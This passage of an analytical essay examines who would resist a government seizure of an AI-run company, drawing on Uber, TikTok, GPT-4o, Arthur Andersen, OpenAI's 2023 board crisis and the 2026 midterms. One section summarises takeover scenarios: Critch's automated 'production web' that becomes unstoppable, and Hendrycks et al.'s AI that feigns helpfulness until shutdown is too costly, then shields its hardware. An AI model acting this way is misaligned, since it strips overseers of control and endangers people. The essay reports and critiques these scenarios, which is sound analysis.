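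Uber had some advantages over TikTok. Its riders lived and voted in the city, and nobody suspected a foreign government of being behind their emails. Uber's fake map also showed riders a specific inconvenience they could expect that month, while TikTok's users had only the company's word that Congress was about to ban their app.

The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry call this sort of strategy "regulatory entrepreneurship" in a 2017 article of that name. They define it as pursuing a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. A company starts in a legal gray area, or breaks the rules, and grows as fast as it can. By the time officials respond, it has enough happy customers to be "too big to ban", and it asks them to defend it. Pollman and Barry think the strategy suits well-funded companies with mass appeal, especially when they are fighting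 state or local laws and can settle disputes through politics instead of in court.

A company run by AI systems can grow in that way at little expense. Uber had to recruit tens of thousands of drivers and open offices city by city, but the freight firm might be able to double in size without hiring anyone, so it could become too big to ban before a legislature held its first hearing.

But Uber's victory was temporary. By 2018 New York had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles, up from about 63,000 three years earlier, and several taxi drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. Uber campaigned again, this time with support from civil rights leaders who pointed out that taxis often refused to pick up Black passengers. In August 2018 the City Council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing most new licenses for a year, and gave the city power to set minimum pay for drivers.

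Uber's growth had protected it but also created organized opponents. The council had chosen a rule that took almost nothing away from riders immediately, because every car already on the road could stay. Existing drivers could even benefit, since they would face fewer new competitors. For a government dealing with the freight firm, a freeze on new customers might be much easier to pass than a takeover. It would hurt the share price, but existing customers would hardly notice it.

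### GPT-4o

Users can also become attached to a particular AI model, and may then turn against the company that owns it. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. One of them was GPT-4o, which many people found warmer and more encouraging. Some had used it for months as a confidant or a writing partner, and a few described losing it as a bereavement. Users filled online forums with complaints, started petitions and threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

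OpenAI gave way the next day, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers would be able to choose GPT-4o again. They could within days. He also promised plenty of notice before any future withdrawal. People using the free version didn't get it back.

OpenAI tried again on January 29, 2026, announcing that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with several other models. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users by then, so that could have been several hundred thousand people. A petition to keep the model drew about 20,000 signatures, and some users wanted OpenAI to publish the model so that they could run it themselves. This time, OpenAI withdrew it on schedule. Some business customers kept limited access until April, and software developers could still use versions of the model through a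 separate service.

The 0.1% figure probably understates the attachment, because only paying customers could choose GPT-4o. But most of the people who complained in August must have moved on. OpenAI had since made its newer models friendlier and let users adjust their tone, so those users had a tolerable substitute. It also gave notice this time, though only two weeks. And it had a stronger reason to hold firm, because several families had sued, claiming that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and mental health crises.

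These users were protesting against OpenAI, and many would presumably have welcomed a new owner that promised to keep GPT-4o available forever. So a government that wanted to seize a company selling AI companions might be able to win over its most devoted customers by guaranteeing that their companions would not change. The shareholders could not assume that customers who loved the product would side with them.

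Officials would find the guarantee much harder to give if they were seizing the company because its model was dangerous. They would have to change or withdraw the model customers wanted to keep, so a promise of continued service wouldn't help. GPT-4o's users rejected a newer model from the same company, whereas TikTok's users could accept a new owner as long as their videos kept playing.

### Which customers would call

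The freight firm's customers are less emotionally attached to its software. The firm takes in $2 billion a year from 3 million customers, or about $667 each. If its customers called at the rate TikTok's users called the busier House offices, they would make slightly less than one call per office.

Spending varies widely around that average. Suppose 1% of the customers bring in half the revenue. Those 30,000 businesses would each spend about $33,000 a year and have good reason to care. But the larger ones probably have accounts with other freight brokers already, and would move their shipments before calling a senator. People who book a truck once a year wouldn't bother to do either.

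The most likely protesters are small businesses that rely on the firm for weekly shipments and the truckers who carry the loads. In the survey that McClain describes, 57% of TikTok users who opposed a ban said a major reason was that it would hurt people who relied on the app for income, compared with 31% of opponents who didn't use it. TikTok's new American company claims 7.5 million business users, according to SiliconANGLE's *That was a long wait* (2026), or about 17,000 for every House district. A representative would find a few hundred local employers harder to ignore than a teenager's phone call. If the freight firm wanted to organize a defense, it should begin with the truckers in towns where it supplies most of the work.

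Officials could quiet many of these people by keeping the service going, as the FDIC did with the depositors at Silicon Valley Bank. If bookings continued under a new owner and prices rose by 10%, the average customer would pay about $67 more a year, which is unlikely to provoke mass protest. The truckers would be harder to satisfy, because if a new manager cut their rates by 10%, they would lose a tenth of their income from the firm. A government could guarantee their rates for a year or two, though this would cost the company's buyer money.

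Continued service depends on the firm's cooperation, though, or at least on the AI systems working properly after officials take over. TikTok shut itself down before anyone had enforced the law, and Uber showed its riders an imaginary shortage of cars. The freight firm's AI managers could similarly suspend all bookings as soon as the government announced its plans. That would give customers an immediate reason to call Congress, but it would also leave food spoiling in warehouses. Customers might then decide that a firm willing to do that to them should not stay under the same control.

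## Employees: Arthur Andersen in 2002 and OpenAI in 2023

Employees can lose their income if the firm closes, whereas a freight customer can book trucks elsewhere. They also know how the firm works, so they can threaten to quit and leave it unable to operate. In 2002 the staff of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen campaigned unsuccessfully against a federal prosecution of the firm, and nearly all of them lost their jobs. In 2023 OpenAI's staff made the board reverse its firing of chief executive Sam Altman within five days.

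### The end of Andersen

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company whose accounts turned out to be fraudulent. On October 17, 2001, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, told Enron it had opened an inquiry. Six days later, according to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), Andersen's Houston staff began destroying Enron documents on a large scale. On November 9, the day after the SEC's subpoena arrived, a partner's secretary emailed colleagues telling them to stop.

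A grand jury indicted Arthur Andersen as a firm on March 14, 2002, on one count of obstructing justice. SEC rules barred a convicted felon from auditing public companies without a waiver, and the SEC would not promise one. Andersen's lawyers called the indictment a death sentence before trial. The firm had 28,000 partners and employees in the United States, few of whom had worked on Enron.

Hundreds of employees chanted outside the courthouse when Andersen's lawyers appeared there, and others rallied in Houston, Washington and Philadelphia. The firm built an internal web page to help staff write to Congress and reportedly spent $1.5 million on public relations. A two-page newspaper advertisement, headed "Injustice for all", described the employees, retirees and families at risk. Prosecutors still did not drop the charge.

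Justice Department prosecutors had already heard the argument about innocent employees from Andersen's lawyers, who made it in long meetings before the indictment. The same argument had worked in 1996, when a federal prosecutor investigating Andersen over a real estate fraud agreed not to press charges, partly to spare employees who had done nothing wrong. But in June 2001 the firm settled SEC fraud charges over another client and accepted a court order not to break the securities laws again. Four months later it was shredding Enron's papers, which made a second appeal for mercy much less convincing.

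The two sides discussed a settlement that would have put the charge on hold. Brickey reports that Andersen proposed one, with outside monitoring and new management, but would not admit wrongdoing as a firm. Samuel Buell, a law professor and former Enron prosecutor, puts more of the blame on Andersen. In his account, quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*, the government offered such a deal before and after the indictment, and Andersen refused each time.

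Delta Air Lines, FedEx and Merck had left Andersen by the time the court unsealed the indictment, and a partner at one rival firm said that at least 50 Andersen clients had approached him in the first weeks of March. In June a jury convicted Andersen, which agreed to stop auditing public companies by the end of August. By then fewer than 3,000 of its American staff remained. Ainslie's *Indicting corporations revisited* puts the job losses at about 28,000, though many of these people moved to the rivals that took over Andersen's clients. The court sentenced Andersen to a $500,000 fine and five years' probation.

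On May 31, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The statute made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold or destroy documents. The Congressional Research Service's *Jury Instructions* (2005) explains that the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that anyone knew they were doing wrong. For Andersen's staff, as for Princeton/Newport's partners, the successful appeal came after the business was gone.

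Andersen was already expecting to lose up to a quarter of its American revenue without an indictment, but Brickey goes too far in concluding that the firm's own failings brought it down. A firm can survive a loss of that size, but an auditor of public companies can't survive a ban on auditing them. The employees could do little about either problem, because the clients needed an auditor that investors trusted and the prosecutors didn't need Andersen to exist.

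### Prosecutors and innocent employees

Arthur Andersen's collapse helped protect employees of other companies. In 2005 prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, another big accounting firm, for selling illegal tax shelters, but they did not seek a conviction. KPMG admitted wrongdoing, paid $456 million and accepted an outside monitor. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said the decision took account of innocent workers and the wider economy.

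KPMG had signed a deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a charge but put it on hold while the company pays a penalty, reforms itself and cooperates, and they drop the charge if the company keeps its promises. A non-prosecution agreement is a similar bargain without a charge.

When prosecutors charged Andersen, they already had instructions to consider the effect on employees. Prison Legal News' *Collateral Consequences Weighed for Corporations, Not for Individuals* traces this guidance to a 1999 memo by Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general. Andersen's collapse gave prosecutors a reason to take it more seriously.

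The current version, in the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, lists 11 factors for prosecutors to consider before charging a company, including whether there would be "disproportionate harm to shareholders, pension holders, employees, and others not proven personally culpable". A later passage adds investors and customers but provides only that prosecutors "may" consider such harm. Harm to innocent people alone does not rule out prosecution, since almost every corporate conviction causes some. It counts for less if the wrongdoing was widespread or the shareholders profited heavily from it, even unknowingly. The department also discourages repeated agreements with the same company.

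None of this gives employees an enforceable right. The principles state that they create no rights in court, so nobody could sue if a prosecutor ignored 28,000 jobs.

Prosecutors had rarely used these agreements before Andersen's collapse. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a critical study by the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 535 from 1992 to mid-2019, including 21 in the first half of 2019. Corporate convictions had fallen to 99 in 2018, the fewest since records began in 1996. But Haugh and McCartney (2024) found that the agreements made up only about a fifth of the department's criminal dispositions of companies over the previous 14 years, and that they routinely carried penalties about ten times those imposed on convicted companies. Prosecutors seem to use them mostly for big companies, where more jobs are at stake.

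Their use has declined since. In 2024 the department made 22 such agreements and obtained 75 guilty pleas, according to Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2024 Year-End Update*. The firm's later count, which includes some decisions not to prosecute, fell from 104 resolutions in 2024 to 74 in 2025, according to its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026). Paul Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* lists far fewer for 2025, with 21 guilty pleas, five non-prosecution agreements, three deferred prosecution agreements and five declinations. The two firms must be counting different things, but guilty pleas are the majority in both sets of figures.

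The department's Fraud Section, which handles many of the largest cases, still prefers to settle. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Takeaways From DOJ Fraud Section's 2025 Year in Review*, it made seven agreements and obtained two guilty pleas in 2025. But it also indicted three companies, its first corporate indictments in 15 years, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Fraud Section 2025 Year-in-Review*.

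A&O Shearman's *US enforcement trends 2025 retrospective* describes a policy that almost the whole Justice Department has followed since March 2026. A company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly fixes the problem can avoid prosecution. One that reports late but still cooperates may get a non-prosecution agreement. A company's conduct now does more to keep it out of court than the number of people it employs.

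An agreement with prosecutors could resemble a partial seizure of the freight-booking firm. Prosecutors who had caught its AI systems booking loads for smugglers might offer to defer the charge for three years if the firm paid $200 million, replaced its AI manager and let a monitor inspect its bookings. The owners would keep their shares, but officials would have a strong say in how the company ran. Officials would not have to pay for that influence or justify it at a hearing, because the firm would have agreed to it.

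### Does a conviction destroy a company?

Andersen's staff lost their jobs because a conviction closed the firm, but Andersen may have been unusual. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, studied publicly traded companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010 and found that none had failed because of the conviction.

Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from Markoff's draft. Of 51 convicted companies, 36 were still trading on the same exchange under the same name, 11 had merged or been bought on favorable terms, and four had failed for reasons other than their convictions. Markoff concludes that prosecutors should convict more companies and reserve deferred prosecution for those whose core business a conviction would threaten.

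This is good evidence that most large companies can survive a conviction, but it doesn't show that prosecutors were wrong to worry. They had presumably offered agreements to many of the companies they thought a conviction would destroy, so those companies aren't in the sample. Even if prosecutors had chosen the 51 companies at random, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. Andersen is also missing from the sample because it was a partnership.

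Markoff's test gives a mixed result for the freight firm. Most of its customers don't need a freight broker with a clean record, and would probably keep booking as long as the trucks arrived. After a conviction, the firm could still lose its government work, and perhaps permits it needs to operate. The bigger worry is still that truckers would demand payment in advance. On this evidence, the owners couldn't honestly tell a prosecutor that a conviction would put the firm out of business, so they would have to show which permit or supplier it would lose.

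### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees faced a private board that had clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and it did not have to ask investors or staff. On Friday, November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

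Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision just before the public did. Over the weekend, investors pressed the directors to take Altman back, but they appointed a new interim chief executive instead. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 people eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. By early Wednesday, OpenAI had announced an agreement for Altman to return under a mostly new board.

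Employees probably wanted Altman back for financial reasons as well as out of loyalty. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put in doubt a sale that staff had expected to make them rich that winter. The investors also had a financial interest in his return, though they had little legal power over the nonprofit. Some explored a lawsuit, but the employees' threat worked before a court had to rule.

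The OpenAI employees' letter worked because most of the directors wanted the company to survive. One director, Helen Toner, reportedly told executives that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission of making AI safe and beneficial. If the whole board had believed that and acted on it, the letter would have had no force. Andersen's employees faced this problem because the Justice Department was willing to see their firm close.

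Microsoft's offer mattered as much as the signatures. Microsoft already had rights to much of OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it, so the staff could plausibly have rebuilt the company there. If the board had held out, it might have been left with the name, the software and very few people who could improve it.

A threat of mass resignation would be less effective against a government. OpenAI's directors depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, whereas federal officials could pay the bills from public funds while they looked for new staff. They could also threaten any rival that hired the employees who left. Microsoft, for example, sells a great deal to the government, and Anthropic's customers became nervous in 2026 when the Pentagon objected to Anthropic. But officials could not order the employees to stay, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor. The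 steel company presidents cooperated when Truman took the mills, and he would have been in serious trouble if they and their engineers had all resigned.

### Sixty employees

The freight firm's 60 employees would have little political weight. Andersen had about 64 American employees for each of the 435 House districts, so the freight firm has slightly fewer employees nationwide than Andersen had in an average district. A courthouse protest by all 60 might not make the evening news. A prosecutor weighing harm to innocent people would have to give more attention to the 40,000 shareholders and 3 million customers, though the department's principles give less weight to shareholders who have profited from widespread crime.

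Their threat to resign would also be weaker than the one at OpenAI. If 57 of the 60 left on a Monday, the AI systems would still quote prices and book trucks on Tuesday. Problems would build up, perhaps over disputed invoices or a server fault that needed someone on site, but the government might have weeks to hire replacements.

The government could also pay the staff to stay. A bonus of $1 million each would cost $60 million, or 0.6% of the firm's $10 billion value. The same offer to Andersen's American staff would have cost $28 billion. The owners could make a similar offer first, since $60 million is only 15% of a year's profit. The government can afford to outbid them, but money may matter less to employees who think the seizure is wrong.

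The small workforce would be a much bigger obstacle if officials didn't trust the AI systems. Suppose the average booking is worth $500, so the firm's $5.5 million of daily business is 11,000 bookings. If one person can arrange 20 a day, the work needs 550 people on duty every day. The existing staff could handle only 1,200 bookings, about 11% of the total, even if they all stayed and did nothing else. The other $4.9 million a day would stop until officials found several hundred experienced freight brokers or another AI system that could do the work.

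The effect of having few employees depends on why the government wants the firm. Officials who only want its profits can leave the AI managers in place, and they would find 60 employees easier to deal with than 28,000. If officials think the AI managers are dangerous, they would have to remove them, and nobody at the firm could take over. They might close the firm instead, as prosecutors were prepared to do with Andersen, and employees couldn't prevent that by resigning.

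A few of the 60 could still matter a great deal. Suppose five engineers can use the cryptographic key that controls the AI manager, and each is loyal enough to have only a 20% chance of helping officials. If any of them can use the key alone, there is a 67% chance that at least one will help. If three of the five must act together, the chance that enough of them will help falls to about 6%. These figures assume that the engineers decide separately, but they would talk to each other, and a judge could jail anyone who disobeyed an order to hand over the key. Even so, owners who wanted their staff to be able to resist would do better to divide the key than to hire more people.

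The OpenAI threat was credible because the staff had somewhere else to go, and the freight broker's staff could also try to arrange that. A rival broker would gain little from hiring 60 people who had never booked the loads. It would gain far more if they brought a copy of the AI systems and the records of which truckers were reliable. But taking either without the company's permission would be theft, and a court could freeze the software before anyone left. If the owners had already licensed a copy to a company abroad, much as Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, the business could reopen there while officials were still trying to get access to the original.

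## Forecasts of AI-run firms too many people depend on

The freight-booking firm has few employees, and most of its customers could find another broker within a week. Some AI researchers expect later AI-run firms to be much harder to replace. If people relied on such firms for food, power and income, a government might not dare to seize them even if it had the legal right. Andrew Critch described the best-known version of this scenario in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

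### The production web

Critch imagines a group of automated companies that he calls the production web. In outline, the story goes like this:

1. Researchers publish a method for building software that understands language and can plan. Technology companies use it to sell "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, messages and staff relations and recommend more profitable decisions.
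2. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. It replaces many of them, including some chief executives, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
3. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing, so they can manage without any outside company.
4. One of them builds software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
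5. Each company in effect tries to produce as much as possible. People get plentiful cheap goods, but regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content.
6. People finally realize that the companies' aims conflict with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to daily life, and nobody can stop them.
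7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

Critch tells the story three times with different details. In version 1b, the software replaces engineers before managers. In version 1c, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how that spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries loosen their rules too or fall behind. When people later ask officials to shut the companies down, governments find no way to do it "without engaging in civil war" against the companies and the people who need them to survive.

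These customers would be fighting for their food supply, so they would resist much more strongly than TikTok's users, who phoned Congress to keep an app.

Critch varies the details to show that they matter little. He thinks competition would push the world toward the same result whichever company or bank took each step, just as a group walking to a restaurant keeps going if one person wanders off. On this view, seizing a single company would achieve little. If the government closed the freight firm for refusing safety tests, another AI-run broker might have most of the firm's 3 million customers by the following week.

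He also claims that cheap goods would make it "difficult or impossible" to show legal harm, because American antitrust law relies on the consumer welfare standard. Under this standard, judges mainly ask whether a company's conduct hurts consumers, usually through higher prices or worse products.

Low prices may make an antitrust case against an AI-run firm harder to win, but governments have other laws. A company that poisons drinking water breaks environmental law whatever it charges, and prosecutors could seek forfeiture for smuggling without showing that any customer was overcharged. Eminent domain requires no proof of harm, provided the government pays. Low prices would probably protect these firms more by keeping voters happy than by defeating lawsuits.

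The freight firm is far from this position. American trucking takes in roughly $900 billion a year, so the firm's $2 billion is about 0.2% of the total, and other brokers could absorb its loads. The danger would be greater if many firms used the same AI model. Suppose AI-run brokers handled 60% of the country's freight and officials found a dangerous fault in the model they all relied on. Switching it off would strand about $1.5 billion of freight a day, and shops would soon run short of food.

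### Why the AI chief executive doesn't tell the board

In the comments under Critch's post, another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, asked why any of this would happen if the AI systems were aligned, that is, if they did what their owners wanted. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but would use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. He couldn't see when such a company would start to act against its owners' interests. He also thought a company could look after human values and remain almost as competitive.

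He then asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading. The outcome would be a disaster for the companies too, so their AI managers should want human help to avoid it.

Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI system to stop checking in. At first they would meet regularly, and the board's corrections would keep the system close to what the board wanted. But the meetings would slow the company down. The AI system might warn that fewer meetings would lead to decisions the board liked less, but the board would tell it to hold fewer anyway, because rival boards were doing the same. Every board would wish the others would stop. Critch regards this as a failure to bargain and cites antitrust law as one reason companies might not reach an agreement.

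He also treats alignment as a matter of degree. Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives practically zero, so a company could lose almost everything its owners care about through a million decisions that were each 99.99% right. The calculation assumes that the losses compound and that nobody repairs them. A board that reviewed the company every year could repair many of them, so the disagreement is about whether such reviews would survive competition.

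Critch gives a believable account of how a board could lose touch with its company, but he is less convincing about why every board would stay passive while food ran out. A government considering a seizure would have trouble long before then, because directors who had stopped meeting their AI manager couldn't tell a judge much about what it was doing, and customers might already depend on the firm.

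If Critch is right about the pressure on boards, some owners might welcome government action that also bound their competitors. The freight firm's directors would fight a seizure of their own company but might support a law that required every AI-run broker to hold monthly reviews. Some people in the industry already seem to want this kind of outside help. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development.

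Shareholders also have interests that can conflict with the value of their stock. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. An investor with $250,000 in the freight firm might still back a seizure if the firm threatened something they valued more.

### Loyal users, lobbying and AI rights

Critch's companies become indispensable without anyone planning it. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe an AI system that knows its position will improve and behaves helpfully because its makers would otherwise shut it down. Once so many people use it that a shutdown would be extremely costly, it begins to pursue its own goals and protects some of its hardware from being switched off. They also suggest that a dedicated user base, or claims that AI systems have rights,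 could make people reluctant to turn a system off.

Claims that AI systems have rights could lead people who were never a firm's customers to oppose its seizure. A judge would not weigh an AI system's interests, but a voter could object because they believed that retraining the firm's AI manager would wrong it. They could do so even if they had never heard of the firm, just as people object to the treatment of animals they don't own.

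The paper recommends keeping AI systems out of places where shutting them down would be very damaging or impossible, such as critical infrastructure. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar warning about power grids, communications and finance, where a shutdown might disrupt civilization. A small freight broker is probably outside that category, but a broker that booked most of the country's food deliveries would be hard to exclude.

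In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies to turn economic power into political and cultural influence. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. They expect that as AI systems replace workers, companies will have more money and more reason to influence laws and public opinion in favor of further automation, which will bring them still more money. Their historical example is the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping government policy and attitudes to smoking.

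Governments could come to depend on these companies too. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Such a state would also be reluctant to disrupt its main source of revenue. The Treasury wouldn't depend on the freight firm in this way, since a 21% tax on its $400 million profit would raise only $84 million a year.

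But seizure could make the underlying problem worse. If a state took over the AI companies and shared out their profits, citizens would depend on officials for their income, and officials would need little from them in return. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using government to correct the economy can move the problem from the economy to the government. Some people might therefore oppose a seizure even if they disliked the company.

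Building on LoPucki's work on companies without human controllers, Yampolskiy (2018) argues in *Human Indignity* that the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision would let an AI-run corporation turn its wealth into political power more directly, through unrestricted donations to politicians. This overstates the ruling, which let companies spend as much as they liked on their own political advertising but left them banned from donating directly to candidates for federal office. That ban may not limit an AI-run firm much in practice, because the firm can give money to outside groups that buy political advertising.

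### What could still be reversed

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to sort these obstacles. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He lists 15 developments that could stop them, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible.

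Barnett rates dependence on AI and public support for it as difficult to reverse. As AI systems spread through the economy, the armed forces and private life, people will notice the immediate drawbacks of restraint more than the dangers it prevents. Investors will have spent heavily, expecting progress to continue. People may also support AI because it does dangerous work, helps with medicine or keeps them company, though job losses and misuse could turn them against it.

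He considers the influence of AI companies reversible. He expects them to lobby against restraint, perhaps using AI systems to persuade the public, and thinks their leaders tend to believe strongly in the benefits of advanced AI. A government can weaken a lobby with new campaign laws or a change of leadership, but it can't quickly retrain a million workers or rebuild a delivery network.

These ratings are Barnett's judgments, and the two are linked more closely than they look, because his table of how the developments interact lists dependence and company influence as each making the other worse. A company that lost its lobbyists but still delivered the country's food would keep plenty of influence, and that influence would be easy to reverse only while customers could go elsewhere.

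Barnett mainly wants to stop developers from training more dangerous models. His plan would ideally let people keep using existing models, which would reduce the public's objections. Under such a rule, the freight firm could keep booking trucks with its current AI systems. A seizure would test public support more, because it could interrupt a service people already use.

### What AI money bought in 2026

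The congressional elections of November 3, 2026 were an early test of whether AI companies and their backers could buy political protection. Most of their money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate to candidates or coordinate with them. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. By September its affiliate Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

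NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, gives a lower total of $72.3 million for all AI-focused super PACs, counting only independent expenditures reported to the Federal Election Commission.

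Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive than it sounds because most of its general-election money went to safe seats. According to Gage, it picked three competitive general-election races and lost all three. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found the same pattern for crypto and AI super PACs combined. They won safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive ones backed losing candidates.

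The worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

The network's best result came in a New York primary in June. It spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Bores lost. But Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, so the bigger spender lost there too. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

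NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the victory in the Bores race that Brockman, the company's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million. In 2023 the company's staff had used their influence to save their chief executive's job. Neither a government that wanted to seize an AI company nor the company's owners could assume that employees would side with its leaders.

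*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the networks changing tactics before election day in response to hostility from both parties. A summary of his analysis in HR NEWS (2026), *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, reports that the two biggest networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* offers a more flattering explanation, that Leading the Future thought primaries gave it a better chance to make candidates known and shape their views on AI.

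These results count against the simplest version of Yampolskiy's argument, but they cover only one election. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage cautions that the effect of AI money is hard to separate from the national swing. Public First's Democrats won while its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. The tobacco companies also had decades to build their influence, whereas Leading the Future began in August 2025.

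A profitable AI-run firm could afford to join in. The freight firm could match Leading the Future's $54 million with 13.5% of one year's profit. It could give the money to a nonprofit like the network's own Build American AI, which can run political advertisements without naming its donors. But even winning candidates did not always side with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

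The firm would get more for its money if it only wanted to block legislation. A spokesman for Leading the Future said after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. If seizing the firm required a new law, its owners would need only 41 senators to block it. This would not protect them from a prosecutor who used an existing forfeiture law.

### Polls, ballot measures and state laws

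Americans were wary of AI well before the election. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Pew found that nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

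It is less clear how much this affects votes. In the same exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, but HR NEWS notes that AI has not ranked high in polls among the issues that decide votes. Both could be true, since people may call something important when asked about it directly and still care more about prices. None of these questions was about whether the government should take over a company, and someone who wants safety rules may not trust officials to run the business.

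Data centers, the warehouses of computers that AI systems run on, provoked the most effective opposition. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win control of Congress, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes successful candidates in Texas and Ohio who campaigned on it. Data centers have neighbors who worry about their electricity bills, but the freight firm rents its computing power from elsewhere, so it could avoid most of that anger.

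State legislators have also regulated AI developers despite opposition from much of the industry. California's governor vetoed a safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, after OpenAI, Meta and many investors had opposed it. A year later he signed a milder bill, endorsed by Anthropic, that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Wiener will join the House of Representatives with Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Because these laws left users' chatbots working as before, they were much easier to support than a seizure would be.

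### Who would fight for the firm

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose often beats a large group whose members each have only a little to gain. Each member of the small group has good reason to spend time and money on the fight, while almost everyone in the large group would rather let someone else do it.

Suppose officials believe the freight firm's AI systems have a 1 in 4 chance of causing a $20 billion disaster, and that a seizure would prevent it. The expected benefit is $5 billion, spread over about 340 million Americans. Suppose also that a hurried sale brings in $6 billion instead of $10 billion, and that the new owner raises prices by 10% and cuts truckers' rates by 10%. The firm pays 15,000 truckers a total of $1.5 billion a year.

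| Group | People | Total gain or loss | For each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 40,000 | Lose $4 billion | Lose $100,000 |
| Truckers | 15,000 | Lose $150 million a year | Lose $10,000 a year |
| Customers | 3 million | Lose $200 million a year | Lose $67 a year |
| The public | 340 million | Gains $5 billion | Gains about $15 |

In the first year the public gains more than the three groups lose, and the buyer gets a bargain. But hardly anyone will write to a senator over $15, especially when the benefit is avoiding a disaster, while the shareholders and truckers have strong reasons to write. Olson's theory also fits the data center votes, because the neighbors who objected had the most at stake.

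Having a reason to organize doesn't guarantee success. Northern Rock's small shareholders organized for years and got nothing. The truckers might do better, because they could also stop work.

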